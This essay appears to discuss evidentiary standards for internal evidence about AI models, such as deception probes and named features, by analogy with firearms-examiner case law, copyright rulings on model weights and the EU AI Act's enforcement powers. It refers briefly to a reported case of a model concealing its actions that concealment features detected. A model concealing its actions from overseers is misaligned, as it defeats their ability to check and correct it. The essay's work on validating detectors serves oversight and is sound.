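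The prosecution replied that examiners make few false identifications, so they must share a standard. The court answered with the second Ames study, in which examiners who repeated a comparison disagreed with one another 22% to 69% of the time and with their own earlier answers 14% to 38% of the time. These figures depend on the type of evidence and on how the researchers grouped inconclusive results. The court treated the error rate as neutral, since an average across examiners is little evidence of how accurate this examiner was, and she had kept no data on her past comparisons. The method's age and the amount of literature about it counted in favour of admission, but the lack of a common standard outweighed them.

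The court wrongly took a false positive rate of 2.2% to mean a potentially wrongful conviction in one case out of 46. The 2.2% figure is the upper confidence limit from the first Ames study, where the observed rate was 1.5%, and it describes comparisons between different guns, not convictions. At that rate, about one identification in 400 would be false if 900 of every 1,000 guns that police submit are the right gun, and about one in six if only 100 are.

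The harder issue is whether measured accuracy is enough when nobody can state the rule behind the results. Egan accepts that many examiners do better than chance at matching guns, and that a valid method can involve some judgement. PCAST, on which the opinion relies heavily, was willing to treat the examiner's mind as a black box if enough good studies measured its errors, though it also required a consistent procedure. The Oregon court put more weight on the procedure. The draft note to Rule 707 would instead let a low error rate make up for an unexplained result.

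Under the Oregon approach, a court might admit a probe's score as evidence from model internals but exclude the label a researcher gave the feature, even though the label makes the score sound incriminating. A probe with a fixed threshold is easy to replicate because anyone with the same weights, text and code should get essentially the same score, even if nobody knows why the probe works. A researcher who reads twenty examples and names a feature "concealment" is much more like the toolmark examiner.

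The Oregon Court of Appeals (2025) has since relied on *Adams* to reverse another firearms ruling, but the state's Supreme Court has agreed to review the decision. A brief that the ACLU of Colorado (2026) published in a Colorado toolmark case still listed the Oregon decision as under review.

Other courts have allowed such testimony. In *United States v. Hunt* (2023), a federal examiner testified that four cartridge cases came from the same gun. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the trial judge's decision to admit the testimony, according to Midpage's *United States v. Hunt*. The examiner had also counted consecutive matching lines, which others can check. The Tenth Circuit considered only whether the trial judge had abused his or her discretion, whereas Oregon's court decided for itself whether the method was valid, so the same evidence could survive one appeal and fail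 the other. Five months after *Adams*, a federal judge in Florida allowed an examiner to testify to a potential match in a murder trial, as Mealey's *Judge* (2025) reports.

Some judges compromise by limiting how firearms examiners may word their conclusions. *Judging Firearms Evidence* (2024) describes a murder case in Washington DC in which Judge Edelman found too little evidence that examiners can reliably identify a gun. He let the examiner say only that the gun could not be excluded. In *Kobina Ebo Abruquah v. State of Maryland* (Fader, 2023), Maryland's Supreme Court reversed a conviction over an examiner's testimony. The vote was 4–3, and Colorado's highest court has taken up the same issue, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Colorado Supreme Court accepts cases about reliability of gun-to-bullet matching*. Maryland still permits testimony that a gun "could not be excluded", as an appeals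 court confirmed in August 2025 (Mealey's, *Maryland Firearms Examiner's Testimony Is Admissible Under Abruquah, Court Says*, 2025).

An examiner who testifies that a gun "could not be excluded" avoids a false claim of certainty but doesn't tell jurors how many other guns the examiner would also have failed to exclude. An auditor who reports that a developer's model "could not be excluded" as the parent of another should state how many other models the auditor would also have failed to exclude.

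### What two courts decided about weights

In *GEMA v. OpenAI* (November 2025), the Munich court reasoned that a work can be reproduced in a model's weights even if it exists there only as scattered numbers, as long as someone can make it perceptible again. It therefore counted the presence of nine German songs' lyrics in the weights as copying under German law. It also held that the text and data mining exception did not apply, because that exception covers copying for analysis, not lasting storage of a work. The judgment was open to appeal when issued.

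The English High Court decided a narrower question that month in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty had dropped its claims about the training of Stable Diffusion, because it lacked evidence that the training happened in Britain, and its copyright claims about the images the model produced. Its remaining copyright argument was that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could in principle be an infringing copy. But she held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy of the work, and that Stable Diffusion's weights never had. Getty won only a limited trade mark claim over watermarks, and has appealed on the copyright point.

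The rulings therefore address different technical questions. The Munich judges saw song lyrics that the model had reproduced, whereas the remaining claim in London didn't depend on Stable Diffusion reproducing any particular photograph. If a future claimant in England could extract hundreds of near-identical copies of photographs from a model, a judge would find it much harder to conclude that the weights contain only patterns, but might still require proof of how the weights store an image.

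An examiner preparing for either court should start with extraction. Analyzing the model's internals becomes useful when its outputs don't settle the issue, for example if the developer has added a filter that blocks lyrics the model could otherwise reproduce.

### The European Commission's powers

Regulators can act without waiting for a lawsuit. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include large language models. It can demand documents from a developer. If the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. For the evaluation, it can request access to the model through an interface or by other technical means, including source code.

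The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine the developer for breaking the rules or refusing access, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

These powers could give outside examiners far more access than they usually get, but they don't settle what the examiners may conclude. The Act requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them with protocols and tools that reflect "the state of the art", and the accompanying code of practice calls for valid, reproducible evaluations. Neither these nor the American rules set a maximum false positive rate for a deception probe, a minimum number of innocent test cases or a rule for naming features. The Commission could in principle base part of a sanction on an internal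 signature that nobody has properly validated, and the developer would then have to persuade a court that the evidence was too weak.

### A standard for each use

A single threshold for all internal evidence would be a mistake, because decisions differ in what an error costs. Let A be the cost of acting against a model that is in fact safe, B the cost of failing to act against a dangerous one, and p the probability that it is dangerous. Acting is worthwhile when the expected cost of inaction is greater:

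p × B > (1 − p) × A, so p > A/(A + B)

If releasing a dangerous model is 50 times as bad as delaying a safe one for a week, a developer should delay once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. If punishing an innocent company is nine times as bad as failing to punish a guilty one, a regulator should punish only when the probability of guilt exceeds 90%. Nobody can state these ratios exactly, but the two decisions clearly shouldn't require the same evidence.

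| Use | What it may lead to | Minimum evidence | What the examiner discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigative lead | Closer reading, more tests, a short delay | Some evidence that the method does better than chance | A log of every analysis, kept for later |
| Audit finding | Repairs, or conditions on release | Measured error rates on similar cases and a matched innocent comparison | Code, data and thresholds, to the developer and the client |
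| Regulatory sanction | A fine, or withdrawal of the model | The same, plus a blind second examination and support from experiments or other records | Everything, with access for the developer's expert to re-run it |
| Court proof | Liability or a conviction | The same, plus a likelihood ratio against the other side's best explanation and the examiner's own results on test cases | Everything, with access for both sides' experts |

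Evidence can meet the standards further down the table as examiners do more work on it. The concealment features Anthropic reported in the configuration-file case are a good investigative lead, and testing them on authorised clean-ups could help turn them into an audit finding. For use in court, an outside expert would also need to repeat the work on the same model.

American civil courts usually require a claim to be more probable than not, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. These standards apply to the whole case, so a modest likelihood ratio from a probe might help to decide a civil claim that is also supported by emails and training logs, but it should almost never be enough to prove a criminal charge by itself.

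### The cost of missed detections

The most serious objection to strict standards is that they let dangerous models through. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free because imprisoning an innocent person is so terrible. A model has no comparable claim to liberty, and the people a dangerous model might harm are not represented in the dispute. No current lie detector for AI models comes close to the standard for court proof, so a regulator who had to wait for one that did might never act on internal evidence.

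Suppose 20 of 1,000 sessions contain serious concealment. At a strict setting, a detector catches 20% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, so it finds four of the 20 with about one false alarm. At a loose setting, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 5%, so it finds 18 with 49 false alarms. The loose setting is the right choice if a false alarm only takes an hour of someone's time, but not if every flag leads to a public accusation of fraud.

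The objection is therefore right about leads and release decisions, and the graded standard should be changed to meet it in those cases. A developer that wants to release a powerful model is asking others to bear a risk, so it should have to show that its tests would have detected a problem. Requiring validation makes release harder in such cases, because reassuring findings must be validated as well as alarming ones.

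However, a test that carries no information is useless even when the stakes are high. If a model has a 1% chance of being dangerous and a probe gives a positive result equally often for safe and dangerous models, the chance is still 1% after a positive result. If positive results are three times as common for dangerous models (a likelihood ratio of 3), the chance rises to about 3%, which would be enough to justify the week's delay in the earlier example. An examiner therefore needs at least a rough comparison with innocent cases even to use a result as a lead, though a few dozen cases might be enough at first.

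People who raise the objection also sometimes underestimate the harm false alarms do. A delayed model might have found security flaws or helped doctors, and engineers who investigate 50 false warnings may ignore the next one. Any hold based on unvalidated internal evidence should therefore have a deadline, perhaps 30 days, by which examiners either bring the evidence up to the standard of an audit finding or lift the hold.

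When the tests are still inconclusive at the deadline and the possible harm is still enormous, a regulator might reasonably extend the hold. It should give the reason, which is that a mistake could be catastrophic. It should not describe the model as deceptive, because the evidence for that is no stronger than it was on the first day.
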